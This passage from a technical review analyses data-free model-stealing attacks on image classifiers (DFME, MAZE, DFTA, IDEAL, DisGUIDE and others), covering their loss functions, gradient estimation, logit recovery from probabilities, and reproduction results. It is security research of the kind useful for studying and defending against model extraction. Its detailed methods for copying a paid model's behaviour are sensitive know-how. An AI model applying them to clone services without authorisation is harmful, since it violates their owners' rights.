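The last expression is DFME's $\ell_1$ loss, the sum of the absolute gaps between logits. Its derivatives are +1 or −1 however small the gaps become, whereas those of the KL divergence shrink as the substitute improves. The derivative of the KL divergence with respect to the substitute's logit $w_i$ is $S_i-T_i$. If the target returns (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the substitute returns (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), the three derivatives are −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If the substitute improves to (0.67, 0.22, 0.11), they shrink to −0.03, 0.02 and 0.01.

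To get the gradient at the image, the chain rule combines these factors with the slopes of both models. When the models are close, the results are roughly

$$\nabla_x\,\mathrm{KL}\approx\sum_i \delta_i\,(\nabla_x T_i-\nabla_x S_i),\qquad \nabla_x\,\ell_1=\sum_i \mathrm{sign}(v_i-w_i)\,(\nabla_x v_i-\nabla_x w_i),$$

where $\delta_i$ is the relative gap between the two probabilities for class $i$. Both gradients shrink if the substitute's slopes approach the target's. The KL gradient has the extra factor $\delta_i$, which is also heading for zero, so it should vanish faster and leave the generator with little to learn from. Truong and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis and say that a rigorous proof would need further assumptions. Their measurements fit it: as the substitute's accuracy rose, the KL gradient at the image fell sharply, and the $\ell_1$ gradient fell more slowly and by less.

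Fang and colleagues had already reached a similar conclusion with full access to the teacher. On CIFAR-10, the mean absolute error gave a more accurate student than the squared error, the KL divergence or a mixture of squared and absolute error. For classification, they also preferred the plain mean absolute error to a version that, like DaST's $e^{-d}$, weakens the generator's gradient when disagreement is large.

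An attacker who wants the $\ell_1$ loss faces an obstacle, because most services return probabilities and not logits. Taking logarithms nearly solves it:

$$\log T_i = v_i-\log\sum_j e^{v_j}$$

The second term is the same for every class, so the log-probabilities are the logits shifted by one unknown constant, which differs from image to image. DFME removes the constant by subtracting the mean of the log-probabilities. For the probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the logarithms are −0.36, −1.61 and −2.30, with a mean of −1.42. Subtracting it leaves 1.07, −0.19 and −0.88, which a softmax turns back into 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the substitute's logits were 0.23, 0.23 and −0.46, which correspond to (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), the $\ell_1$ loss would be about 1.67.

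The recovered numbers equal the true logits only if the true logits average zero. Truong and colleagues checked three architectures and found averages within about 0.00002 of zero, so the recovery was almost perfect. The plain log-probabilities were off by about 4 to 5. The average is probably near zero because each update in ordinary training raises some logits and lowers others by amounts that sum to zero, while weight decay, a routine penalty on large weights, pulls any initial average towards zero.

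A substitute that matched the recovered logits exactly would match the target's probabilities whatever the true average logit was, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Matching the uncorrected log-probabilities exactly would also work, but their shift varies from image to image and the substitute has to learn it too, which apparently makes training harder. On CIFAR-10, the substitute reached 73.2% accuracy without the correction and 88.1% with it. On SVHN, an easier task, the gap was under one percentage point.

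Rounding can also prevent the recovery. A service that reports two decimal places returns 0.00 for most of the unlikely classes, and the logarithm of zero is undefined.

### The published results and two attempts to repeat them

Kariyappa and colleagues tested MAZE on FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing), SVHN, GTSRB (German traffic signs) and CIFAR-10, using 30 million queries for each dataset. The normalized accuracy, which is the copy's accuracy divided by the target's, ranged from 0.91 to 0.99. On CIFAR-10 the target was a ResNet-20, a fairly small image network, and the copy classified 89.85% of the test images correctly, for a normalized accuracy of 0.97.

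Truong and colleagues attacked a larger network, a version of ResNet-34, and used a smaller version of the same design, ResNet-18, as the substitute. On SVHN, 2 million queries produced a copy with 95.2% accuracy, against the target's 96.2%. On CIFAR-10, where the target scored 95.5%, the copy reached 88.1% after 20 million queries and 89.9% after 30 million. Replacing the $\ell_1$ loss with the KL divergence, with everything else unchanged, lowered the copy's CIFAR-10 accuracy at 20 million queries to 76.7%.

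At 30 million queries, the two attacks produced copies of almost identical accuracy on CIFAR-10. MAZE looks better after normalizing by the target's accuracy because its target was less accurate. Its score is also hard to reconcile with the argument against the KL divergence, since MAZE used that loss and still came within three percentage points of its target. Using ten directions and replaying old images may have made up for a shrinking gradient, or the MAZE result may be hard to reproduce.

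Kariyappa and colleagues declined to share their code, so Truong and colleagues rebuilt MAZE from the description in the paper. Their best copy on CIFAR-10 reached only 45.6%, about 44 points below the original result. The experiment wasn't an exact repeat, because they attacked their own ResNet-34 target and list the result under a budget of 20 million queries, but those differences can't easily explain so large a gap. DFME with the KL divergence reached 76.7% against the same target with the same budget, so a much better copy was possible with that target and loss. The rebuilt MAZE also worked reasonably well on SVHN, where it reached 91.1%. The most likely explanation is a setting that the paper left out or that the rebuild got wrong. Truong and colleagues say that their own method seems sensitive to such settings, and that their query budgets exclude the queries used to tune them. An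 attacker who tuned the settings against a real target would need more queries for every trial.

DFME did better when others reran it, though it too fell short of its published accuracy. Miura, Hasegawa and Shibahara (2021), in *MEGEX*, started from the public DFME code and used the same architectures and budgets. Over five runs on CIFAR-10, the copy's accuracy averaged 80.6% with the $\ell_1$ loss, against the published 88.1%, and 72.1% with the KL divergence. The $\ell_1$ loss was therefore still better, by 8.5 points compared with the original 11.4. In a few trials the copy did not learn at all, and Miura and colleagues restarted any run that was still below 40% accuracy after 10 million queries. An attacker has no test set on which to check this, and each abandoned run would add 10 million queries to the total.

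### How much the target's gradient is worth

Kariyappa and colleagues tested how much rough gradient estimates hurt MAZE by giving it the target's exact gradient, which a real attacker would not have. At reduced query budgets, the exact gradient made the copies 3.8% more accurate on average. At 30 million queries, the difference was negligible. For MAZE, then, estimates from ten random directions work nearly as well as the real gradient if the attacker can make enough queries. The experiment compares only exact and estimated gradients, so it does not show how well a generator would work with no gradient from the target.

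Truong and colleagues ran the opposite test and made the signal worse. They kept DFME's single direction but reversed the estimated gradient at random half the time. The estimates kept the same size and lay along the same lines, but on average they no longer pointed uphill. On CIFAR-10, the substitute never exceeded 20% accuracy, where guessing gives 10%. So a direction only one degree short of perpendicular to the true gradient can train the generator, provided it reliably points uphill.

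This result is weaker evidence for the value of the target's gradient than it first appears. DFME estimates the gradient of the whole disagreement, so reversing the estimate reverses the substitute's part as well as the target's. The test shows that the generator needs some signal about how to increase the disagreement, but not that the signal has to come from the target. A better test would remove only the target's part, as DaST does, and keep DFME's loss, networks and schedule the same.

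Some services explain a prediction by marking the pixels that influenced it most, and MEGEX uses these explanations to get the target's gradient. The simplest kind, called Vanilla Gradient, returns the slope of each class probability with respect to every pixel, which is the table $J_T(x)$ missing from the generator's derivative. For a CIFAR-10 image, the table has 30,720 numbers, compared with ten probabilities in an ordinary reply. The attacker inserts the table into the chain rule and gets the generator's exact gradient without querying altered copies of the image. Each generator step then needs one query per image, so an iteration takes six-sevenths as many queries as DFME and three-eighths as many as MAZE for the same batch size.

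On CIFAR-10, Miura and colleagues' copies, made using exact gradients, averaged 72.1% accuracy after 1 million queries, 90.4% after 10 million and 92.3% after 20 million. Their runs of DFME reached 33.6%, 74.5% and 80.6% at the same query counts. The 92.3% is also higher than DFME's published 88.1% and close to the 93.3% that Fang and colleagues reached with full access to a teacher as accurate as this target.

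These gains are much larger than the ones in MAZE's test, but the two results are compatible because MAZE compared the exact gradient with an estimate from ten directions, whereas MEGEX compared it with an estimate from one. In both, the advantage of exact gradients shrank as the query budget grew. For MEGEX, it fell from 38.5 points at 1 million queries to 11.7 at 20 million. On SVHN, the copies finished at 92.5% with either exact or estimated gradients. When the loss was the KL divergence, copies on CIFAR-10 also reached the same accuracy either way, 72.1%. This supports the view that the problem is the KL loss itself rather than errors in estimating its gradient.

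An ordinary black-box attacker cannot count on getting such explanations. The method also needs the gradients for every class. Miura and colleagues tested it only with Vanilla Gradient, and smoothed or averaged explanations might reveal too little.

*Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing* (Beetham, Kardan and colleagues, 2023) provides the strongest evidence against using extra queries to estimate the target's gradient. The method trains two substitutes on the target's outputs and uses the second in place of the target when training the generator. On synthetic CIFAR-10 images, the resulting gradient was closer to the true one than DFME's estimate. The substitute reached 91.34% accuracy, compared with 88.10% for DFME, with five-sevenths as many queries for the same number of training steps.

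DFME's estimate is almost perpendicular to the true gradient, so it is easy to be closer on a single image. The errors in DFME's random estimates also tend to cancel over thousands of updates, whereas a substitute's gradient can be wrong in the same way until further training corrects it. Even so, Beetham and colleagues' generator, which started from scratch and used no gradient from the target, produced images that were more useful for training the substitutes than DFME's were. The attack needs the target's answers but does not seem to need its gradient.

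## Generators trained for balanced and varied images instead of disagreement

DaST, MAZE and DFME all reward the generator for images on which the target and the substitute disagree. In *Towards Efficient Data Free Black-box Adversarial Attack* (CVPR 2022), Zhang, Li and colleagues proposed dropping that reward. They blame the contest between generator and substitute for the instability and collapse they saw in DaST and DFME, and argue that a black-box attacker can't measure disagreement accurately enough to train a generator on it. More precisely, the attacker can get the exact disagreement on an image with one query, but not its gradient. In their method, which later papers call DFTA, the generator only has to supply images of every class, and the substitute alone learns from the target.

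### How DFTA trains the two networks

Each DFTA epoch has two stages. In the first, the attacker resets the generator to random weights and draws 256 random inputs, each with a random class. The attacker then trains the generator for ten rounds to make images that the substitute puts in those classes, keeping the substitute's weights fixed and sending no queries to the target. In the second stage, the attacker sends saved images to the target and trains the substitute on the answers.

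The generator's loss for an image $x$ with label $\hat y$ is

$$L_G = \mathrm{CE}\big(S(x),\hat y\big) + \alpha L_H, \qquad \mathrm{CE}\big(S(x),\hat y\big) = -\sum_i \hat y_i \log S_i(x)$$

where $L_H$ is a class-balance loss and $\alpha$ sets its weight. If the label puts everything on one class $n$, the first term is $-\log S_n(x)$, which is DaST's label-control loss. DFTA therefore keeps the part of DaST's loss that controls the class and removes the $e^{-d}$ that rewards disagreement. Like Zhou and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues would have preferred to use the target's prediction here and put the substitute's in its place.

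The labels are randomly smoothed versions of the chosen classes. In a three-class task, "cat" might become (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) for one image and (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) for another. The cross-entropy is lowest when the prediction equals the label, so these labels train the generator to make one image that the substitute classifies as a cat with 90% confidence and another with 80%. The smoothing should make images within a class more varied, but the researchers did not test it separately.

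The generator's stated goal is to produce images distributed like the target's training data, on the reasoning that the target would then make similar predictions on both. The loss depends on the converse, that images with the right predictions resemble the training data. This doesn't follow, because a classifier can be very confident about a meaningless pattern.

The DFTA paper is also inconsistent about how many images to send per epoch, so anyone rebuilding the method has to choose. The printed algorithm saves the batch from each of the ten rounds and trains the substitute on all 2,560 images. Over the stated 400 epochs, that would take about a million queries, four times the CIFAR-10 budget. Elsewhere, the paper gives 256 queries per epoch, which is one batch.

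### Balance across a batch and confidence in each image

Drawing the classes at random ought to balance them already. However, Zhang, Chen and Lyu (2022), in *IDEAL*, a closely related attack for targets that return only hard labels, found that the substitute's predictions still favoured some classes. Both attacks therefore add a loss based on batch entropy. For a batch of $B$ images and $C$ classes, the attacker averages the substitute's predictions and takes the entropy of the average:

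$$\bar p = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} S(x_b), \qquad H(\bar p) = -\sum_{i=1}^{C} \bar p_i \log \bar p_i$$

The entropy is zero when the whole average sits in one class, and reaches its maximum, $\log C$, when the average is even. The class-balance loss is $-H(\bar p)$, up to a constant factor, so lowering it evens out the classes. It does not make the individual images clear, as three batches of two images show:

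| Predictions for the two images | Average | Batch entropy | Mean entropy of each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.69 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| (1, 0) and (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |

Batch entropy penalises the last batch, in which both images fall in one class. It cannot separate the balanced, confident batch in the top row from the balanced, ambiguous one below it. The reason is that it adds up two quantities:

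$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_b H\big(S(x_b)\big) + \frac{1}{B}\sum_b \mathrm{KL}\big(S(x_b)\,\|\,\bar p\big)$$

The first sum measures how ambiguous the images are, and the second measures how much their predictions differ from the average prediction. A generator can raise the total by increasing either one, so the cross-entropy term is needed to make the predictions confident. When Zhang, Chen and Lyu removed that term and kept only the balance loss, their copy's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 68.82% to 10.68%, which is close to guessing. Removing only the balance loss lowered it to 62.68%. On MNIST, the balance loss changed accuracy by only about half a percentage point.

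The loss balances the classes because it averages the predictions over the batch before computing entropy. If an attacker computed the entropy of each prediction first and averaged afterwards, the loss would reward ambiguous images. This order is easy to miss in the DFTA paper, which defines entropy for any list of probabilities and introduces the batch average only in the next formula. The paper's formula, $L_H=-H$, is right for a loss that the generator minimises, but its text wrongly says that the classes are even when $L_H$ reaches its maximum. They are even at the minimum, as the IDEAL paper says. The maximum is zero and occurs when every image is in the same class.

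Both papers also divide the entropy by the number of classes, which weakens the balance loss as the number of classes grows. With IDEAL's default weight of 5, the balance loss can change the generator's total loss by at most $5\log(10)/10 \approx 1.15$ for ten classes and 0.23 for 100. An attacker would probably want a stronger balance loss for 100 classes, since they are harder to cover.

### Disagreement moves into the substitute's loss

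DFTA still uses disagreement, but to decide which images the substitute should learn from most. Let $d$ be the distance between the two models' answers on $x$, and let $\hat x$ be an adversarial version of $x$, made by running PGD on the substitute. The substitute's loss is

$$L_S = d\cdot\Big(1 + \beta_1\,\mathbb{1}[T \text{ and } S \text{ differ on } x] + \beta_2\,\mathbb{1}[T \text{ and } S \text{ agree on } \hat x]\Big)$$

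Each bracketed condition equals 1 if the models' top classes meet it and 0 otherwise. With both weights at their default of 1, an image can count once, twice or three times. An image that the models classify differently lies between their decision boundaries, so training the substitute on it should pull the boundaries together. Zhang and colleagues take agreement on $\hat x$ as a sign that the adversarial example transfers and that the boundaries are already close there, and they want the substitute to keep moving in that direction. But the condition doesn't check whether the attack worked, so an image also gets the extra weight if PGD fails and both models still give $\hat x$ its old class.

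Removing the weight for disagreement lowered the attack success rate by 3.4 percentage points on SVHN, 3.2 on CIFAR-10 and 2.8 on CIFAR-100. Removing the weight for transfer lowered it by 3.1, 1.9 and 4.2 points. The transfer figures are harder to interpret because checking $\hat x$ takes an extra query per image. Without this weight, an attacker could query nearly twice as many images within the same budget, and the researchers don't say whether their comparison allowed for that.

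### Stopping the generator early

IDEAL leaves out both extra weights. Its attacker trains a fresh generator for a few rounds, makes one new batch, queries each image once, and trains the substitute with ordinary cross-entropy. Zhang, Chen and Lyu took the idea of a fresh generator from DFTA. In their test, keeping the same generator throughout lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy from 68.82% to 55.32%, a bigger drop than removing the balance loss caused.

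The number of rounds mattered even more. On CIFAR-10, three rounds per epoch gave a copy with 30.25% accuracy, ten gave 68.82% and fifty gave 58.69%. Three rounds leave the images poorly formed. After fifty, the images suit the substitute so well that it labels all of them correctly and learns little from the target's answers. With ten rounds, it labeled only 63.78% of the synthetic images correctly. The substitute therefore still learns from disagreement with the target, but the attacker gets that disagreement by stopping the generator early instead of rewarding the generator for it.

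The right number of rounds is hard to find without real images. The researchers chose five for MNIST and ten for CIFAR-10 by comparing accuracy on the test set. An attacker who guessed three for MNIST would get 65.36% accuracy instead of 96.51%.

These experiments are better evidence that the new method works than that rewarding the generator for disagreement is a mistake. Neither DFTA's ablation nor IDEAL's restores the disagreement reward to the generator's loss while keeping everything else the same, so the improvement could come from the fresh generators and the balance loss. IDEAL reached 68.82% accuracy with only 250,000 hard-label queries, but DFME's published 88.1% shows that training the generator against the substitute can produce a more accurate copy when given soft labels and 20 million queries.

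### Keeping the classes apart

*Delving into Data* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2021), published a year before DFTA, added variety while still training the generator against the substitute. The generator minimises DaST's $e^{-d}$ plus a label-control loss, whose weight is raised from 0.2 to 1. The higher weight partly resolves the conflict between DaST's two terms. When the target agrees with the intended class $n$ and returns a hard label, the loss becomes $S_n-\log S_n$, which is lowest at $S_n=1$ instead of at 0.2 as in DaST.

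The generator also controls the class differently from DaST, which needs a separate branch for each class and so becomes very large when there are many classes. Wang and colleagues turn the class number into an embedding, a list of numbers learned during training. Two small layers convert the embedding into a scale and a shift, which the generator applies at each of the five stages that enlarge the noise into an image. All classes share the rest of the network.

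Two further losses reward variety:

$$L_{rec} = \lVert z_r - z\rVert_1 + \mathrm{CE}(\text{recovered class},\, n), \qquad L_{div} = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{a<b}\cos\big(S(x_a),S(x_b)\big)^2}$$

For $L_{rec}$, an extra network is trained to recover the noise $z$ and the class from the finished image. If the generator made the same "3" from every $z$, the network could not recover $z$, so the loss would stay high. $L_{div}$ compares the substitute's outputs for images of different classes and falls as those outputs overlap less. In the two-image example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0, whereas two predictions of (0.5, 0.5) have a cosine of 1. $L_{div}$ therefore distinguishes the confident batch from the ambiguous one, which batch entropy can't do.

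Clear, well-separated images give little information about exactly where the target's boundaries lie. The attacker therefore runs PGD on each synthetic image against the current substitute and trains on the altered copy as well. PGD makes only small changes and stops just after crossing the substitute's boundary, so the copies lie close to that boundary. Each copy needs its own query to the target.

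Wang and colleagues added the parts one at a time. The table gives untargeted success rates, in percent, with soft labels.

| Version | MNIST | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise and class fed in directly | 29.42 | 8.27 |
| + class embedding | 49.18 | 21.38 |
| + reconstruction loss | 55.21 | 26.31 |
| + separation between classes | 62.82 | 31.27 |
| + adversarial examples | 66.31 | 35.48 |

The largest gain came from better control over the class, before either variety loss was added. The adversarial examples added about four points. The order in which the parts were added may have affected these figures, since a part added late has less left to improve.

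### Bringing the classes closer together

Sun, Cheng and colleagues, in *Exploring Effective Data for Surrogate Training Towards Black-box Attack*, also from CVPR 2022, argue that separating the classes is a mistake. If the images stay far from the decision boundary, they say, the substitute can't learn how the target decides, especially from hard labels. They want the generator to make borderline images directly. For an image meant for class $k$, with substitute logits $w_i$, their similarity loss is based on the gap between the intended class and its closest rival:

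$$\text{gap} = \max_{i\neq k} w_i - w_k$$

For an image of the first class, logits of (5, 3, 1) have a gap of −2, and logits of (5, 4.9, 1) have a gap of −0.1. The loss moves the gap towards zero. An image with a gap near zero is useful to query because the substitute scores two classes almost equally, and the target's output shows which class the substitute should assign.

As printed, the formula sums the gaps over the whole batch and then takes the absolute value, so gaps of +5 and −5 would cancel and give a similarity loss of zero even though neither image is near the boundary. A label-control loss in the same objective discourages this by penalising images in the wrong class, but it is weaker than the similarity loss. With the published weights of 1.2 for label control and 2 for similarity, and only two classes, the two terms together are lowest when the image is exactly on the boundary.

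Sun and colleagues add a loss that encourages variety within each class. For each image of class 0, for example, the attacker takes the probabilities of the other classes and rescales them so that the highest becomes 1 and the lowest 0. The attacker then adds up each class's scores over a group of images, and the loss is the standard deviation of these totals. With four classes, three images that score (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) give totals of (1, 1, 1) and a loss of zero. If all three images were on the border with class 1, the totals would be (3, 0, 0) and the loss would be positive. To minimize the loss, the generator therefore has to explore class 0's borders with every other class.

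The method isn't strictly data-free, because it also trains a discriminator to tell synthetic images from a few thousand borrowed photographs. The generator is rewarded for producing images that the discriminator mistakes for photographs. In the ablation against a VGG-16 network trained on CIFAR-10, with soft labels, label control alone gave a success rate of 18.60% for untargeted attacks. Adding the discriminator raised this to 28.59%. Adding either the similarity or the variety loss as well raised it to about 50%, and adding both raised it to 77.54%. Sun and colleagues judged the similarity loss the more useful of the two. They tested both losses only alongside the discriminator, so it is unknown how much the losses help without borrowed photographs.

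A generator trained only for label control scored 18.60%, lower than the 32.45% DaST scored on the same kind of target in Wang and colleagues' tests. This also suggests that removing the contest between generator and substitute is not enough.

The two groups disagree less than their stated positions suggest, because both train on images near the boundary. Wang and colleagues get these images by altering clear ones with PGD, which takes an extra query for each. Sun and colleagues avoid that query by having the generator make borderline images itself. Sun and colleagues report much better results (75.00% against 26.92% with hard labels on the VGG-16 target), but the borrowed photographs give them an advantage, so the comparison doesn't settle which approach is better.

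### Variety that class balance misses

A batch can have perfect batch entropy even if it just repeats the same ten images, one for each class. In *Power of Diversity*, Wei, Tan and colleagues (2025) use what they call heterogeneity excitation to encourage the variety that an entropy loss leaves out. They also make the generator compete against itself so that its images spread out more.

Wei and colleagues also give the generator text embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. Related words have similar lists, so "cat" should be closer to "dog" than to "truck". Wang and colleagues' generator has to learn its class embedding during the attack, whereas a text embedding brings in knowledge from outside. The attacker needs no photographs for this, but must know what the classes mean. Wei and colleagues report untargeted success rates 14% above the best earlier method on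 CIFAR-10 and 7% above it on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. These results don't separate the effect of the text from that of the added variety.

### What an untrained substitute can teach the generator

DaST's training starts out circular because an untrained substitute guides the generator. This objection applies even more strongly to DFTA and IDEAL, whose generators learn only from the substitute.

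The intended class of a generated image is never used as a training label. The substitute learns from the class the target assigns, so a badly made image uses up a query but doesn't teach the substitute anything false. On SVHN, Zhang, Chen and Lyu found that a network trained on the synthetic images without the target's answers reached 22.64% accuracy, while the copy trained with those answers reached 87.65%. The images were evidently poor examples of their intended digits, but they were still good queries. They worked far better than real photographs from CIFAR-10, which gave a copy with 39.68% accuracy when the target labelled them. The result also weakens the case for DFTA's stated aim of imitating the training data, since a similar method succeeded with images that were nothing like it.

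Zhang and colleagues cite their training curves as further evidence that the substitute can stand in for the target. On MNIST, the substitute's accuracy rose smoothly and levelled off after about 40 epochs, or roughly 10,000 queries at 256 per epoch. As the substitute improves, it guides the next generator better, so training can still succeed even if the substitute is weak at first.

Training a generator from scratch may still waste queries. *DiMEx* (Thesia and Suthar, 2026) reports that generator-based attacks spend thousands of queries getting from noise to meaningful images, which it calls the "cold start" problem. It avoids this by starting from a pretrained image generator. The claim is compatible with DFTA's MNIST curve, because thousands of wasted queries could fit within the first 10,000.

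More classes probably make the start of training harder, since the untrained substitute has to guide the generator towards all of them. After 2 million queries to a CIFAR-100 target with 89.45% accuracy, IDEAL's substitute reached only 36.96%. Zhang, Chen and Lyu attribute such results to the difficulty of generating images diverse enough for so many classes. Recording which classes the target predicts in the first few epochs would show whether the untrained substitute is the cause.

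## Disagreement between two or more substitutes

DFTA and IDEAL avoid needing the target's gradient, which describes how its answer would change if the image changed, by no longer training the generator against the substitute. Other attacks still train the generator against substitutes but remove the target from the generator's loss. The attacker trains two substitutes on the target's answers and rewards the generator for images on which the two disagree. This loss depends only on the substitutes' outputs, so the attacker doesn't need the target's gradient to train the generator.

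### Why a disagreement is worth a query

Suppose one substitute classifies an image as a cat and the other classifies it as a dog. They can't both match the target. If the target returns "cat", the second substitute has something to learn, and if it returns "fox", both do. Beetham and colleagues express this with the triangle inequality:

$$\lVert S_1(x)-S_2(x)\rVert \;\le\; \lVert S_1(x)-T(x)\rVert+\lVert S_2(x)-T(x)\rVert$$

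The right-hand side is the total error of the two substitutes, which the attacker can't differentiate without the target's gradients. The left-hand side contains only the attacker's own networks, so backpropagation gives its exact gradient without querying the target. If the substitutes are a distance of 1 apart, their total error is at least 1, and at least one of them is 0.5 or more from the target. The attacker uses the target's answers only to train the substitutes, so the generator's loss is the same for soft and hard labels.

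Beetham and colleagues also say that increasing the gap between the substitutes ensures that one of them is moving away from the target. That doesn't follow, because the gap is only a lower bound on the substitutes' total error, which can fall while the gap rises. Suppose the target gives "cat" a probability of 0.4 and both substitutes give it 0.9. For that class, the total error is 1.0 and the gap is zero. If the generator alters the image so that the substitutes give 0.6 and 0.2 while the target stays at 0.4, the gap rises to 0.4 and the total error falls to 0.4. The generator gets an exact gradient of the gap, which is only a proxy for the error.

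### When both substitutes are wrong in the same way

The inequality also allows a large error when the gap is zero. In the table below, the target returns (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for cat, dog and fox on each of four images, and the distances are sums of absolute differences.

| Case | First substitute | Second substitute | Distance between substitutes | Total distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | 0 | 0 |
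| One right | (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Wrong in different ways | (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) | (0.2, 0.1, 0.7) | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Wrong in the same way | (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) | 0 | 2.4 |

The substitutes would learn the most from the image in the last row, and a loss measured against the target would rank it first. But the distance between the substitutes is zero for this image, the same as for the image in the first row, from which they would learn nothing. If the substitutes also agree on every similar image, the gradient is zero too, so it gives the generator no direction in which to change.

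Rosenthal, Enouen and colleagues (2023) concede in *DisGUIDE* that two substitutes could in theory come to agree completely on wrong predictions. They report that this never happened in their experiments and suggest retraining if it does, since a second run would turn out differently. But an attacker without real images might not notice the problem, because two correct substitutes would also agree completely.

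Partial agreement on wrong answers is more likely. Adversarial examples transfer because separately trained networks tend to make the same mistakes, but this method depends on the substitutes making different ones. A result from Rosenthal and colleagues suggests that the substitutes share many of their mistakes by the end of training. With hard labels on CIFAR-10, their substitutes averaged 87.33% accuracy individually and reached 87.93% when the attacker combined their predictions. Combining models helps most when their errors differ, and here it added only 0.6 points. Some of the shared errors must be the target's own, which a good copy reproduces, but the target misclassified only about 4.5% of the test images, while the substitutes misclassified nearly 13% on average.

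### Two substitutes in place of one

Beetham and colleagues' method, Dual Students, is a small change to DFME that keeps the same generator and training schedule. In the generator's step, the $\ell_1$ distance between the substitutes replaces the distance from the target. The attacker then sends five new batches to the target and trains both substitutes on the same images and outputs, using the $\ell_1$ loss for soft labels and cross-entropy for hard ones. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 91% with four, five or six substitute steps per generator step, but only 66.59% with one and 76.05% with ten.

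No term in the losses keeps the substitutes different. Two networks with the same design and starting weights would receive identical updates and stay identical, so the method depends on giving them different random starting weights. DisGUIDE also relies on different starting weights, as well as the tiny differences that parallel computation and rounding introduce. Training then tends to reduce the differences between the substitutes, because both learn to match the same answers from the target.

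Dual Students and DisGUIDE both reached higher accuracy than DFME. All the figures here are for soft labels, with a ResNet-34 target and ResNet-18 substitutes. The targets' accuracy was about 95.5% on CIFAR-10 and between 77% and 78% on CIFAR-100.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | Queries (millions) | CIFAR-100 accuracy (%) | Queries (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFME | 88.10 | 20 | 26.46 | 20 |
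| Dual Students | 91.34 | 20 | 45.32 | 20 |
| DisGUIDE | 94.02 | 20 | 69.47 | 10 |

Dual Students saves queries because it uses none to estimate gradients, and perhaps also because its images are better training material. We can separate these two effects using Beetham and colleagues' count of the queries needed to reach a given accuracy on CIFAR-10. The third column below shows the queries that trained DFME's substitute, which are five-sevenths of its total.

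| Accuracy reached | DFME, all queries (millions) | DFME, queries that trained the substitute (millions) | Dual Students, all queries (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 4.89 | 3.5 | 3.57 |
| 80% | 7.02 | 5.0 | 5.54 |
| 85% | 11.56 | 8.3 | 6.43 |

Up to 80% accuracy, the images chosen by disagreement between substitutes were no better than DFME's, and perhaps slightly worse, so the whole saving came from not estimating gradients. The images themselves became more useful only between 80% and 85%. This fits the idea that the second substitute has to learn a good deal about the target before it can stand in for the target, though the pattern comes from a single training curve for each method.

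Beetham and colleagues also added the disagreement reward to Sanyal and colleagues' attack, whose generator isn't trained to find the substitute's errors. They took a substitute already trained by that attack, paired it with an untrained second substitute and a new generator, and trained for another million queries. With hard labels, the first substitute's accuracy rose from 79.61% to 85.06% on CIFAR-10, but only from 35.78% to 36.38% on CIFAR-100. They didn't give the original attack an extra million queries for comparison, so part of the gain may come from longer training.

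### DisGUIDE: more training from each answer

For $N$ images, $K$ classes and substitutes $S_1,\dots,S_C$, DisGUIDE's generator minimises

$$L_G=-\frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathrm{std}\big(S_{1,k}(x_i),\dots,S_{C,k}(x_i)\big)+\lambda L_{div}$$

where std is the standard deviation of the probabilities that the substitutes give to class $k$. This form allows for any number of substitutes, but Rosenthal and colleagues use two. The standard deviation of two numbers is proportional to the gap between them, so the first term is an $\ell_1$ distance between probabilities under another name. The second term, $L_{div}$, is the class-balance loss based on batch entropy, computed from the average prediction of both substitutes. Dual Students has no such term, and Beetham and colleagues blame its weak CIFAR-100 result partly on an uneven spread of classes.

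The balance term can be much larger in magnitude than the disagreement term. The disagreement term is divided by the number of classes, so it can't go below about −0.1 for ten classes or −0.01 for 100, even if the substitutes disagree completely on every image. With the published weights, the balance term can reach −0.46 for ten classes ($\lambda=0.2$) and −0.18 for 100 ($\lambda=0.04$). Training should therefore even out the classes first, then increase disagreement once the balance term can't fall much further.

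DisGUIDE also trains its substitutes for more steps per query than DFME does. After each generator step, it trains both substitutes on one new batch of 256 queries, then on three more batches drawn from up to a million stored images. A budget of 20 million queries allows about 78,000 new batches, so each substitute takes about 312,000 training steps. DFME's substitute takes about 56,000 on the same budget.

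The extra steps don't explain all of the improvement. In a test with 8 million queries and only one stored batch per new batch, each substitute took about 62,500 steps, close to DFME's number, and the pair still reached 92.3%. Using five stored batches raised this to 93.7% but increased the running time from 7.0 to 15.2 hours. It is still unknown how much of the gain comes from disagreement, because Rosenthal and colleagues never ran DisGUIDE without its disagreement loss or with a single substitute. They varied only the stored images and the share of images they converted to grey.

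Its hard-label results have also been hard to match. Rosenthal and colleagues report 87.93% on CIFAR-10 after 8 million queries and 62.04% on CIFAR-100 after 10 million, each the average of five runs. The re-run in *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* reached 81.82% and 50.21%, both after 10 million. The paper notes that the original experiments scaled the target's training images to between −1 and 1, the same range as the generator's output. The re-run left this step out, on the grounds that an attacker would rarely know the target's input range. In a related test, Rosenthal and colleagues found that knowing how the target normalises its images hardly helped (93.45% against 93.36%), but that test used soft labels.

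*CaBaGE* (Rosenthal, Liang and colleagues, 2024) also uses disagreement to decide which images to send. Several generators produce more images than the attacker's query budget allows. The attacker groups them by the class the substitutes predict and takes an equal number from each class, starting with those on which the substitutes disagree most. This filtering uses no queries, but like the loss, it can't detect images that both substitutes get wrong in the same way, so it tends to discard them.

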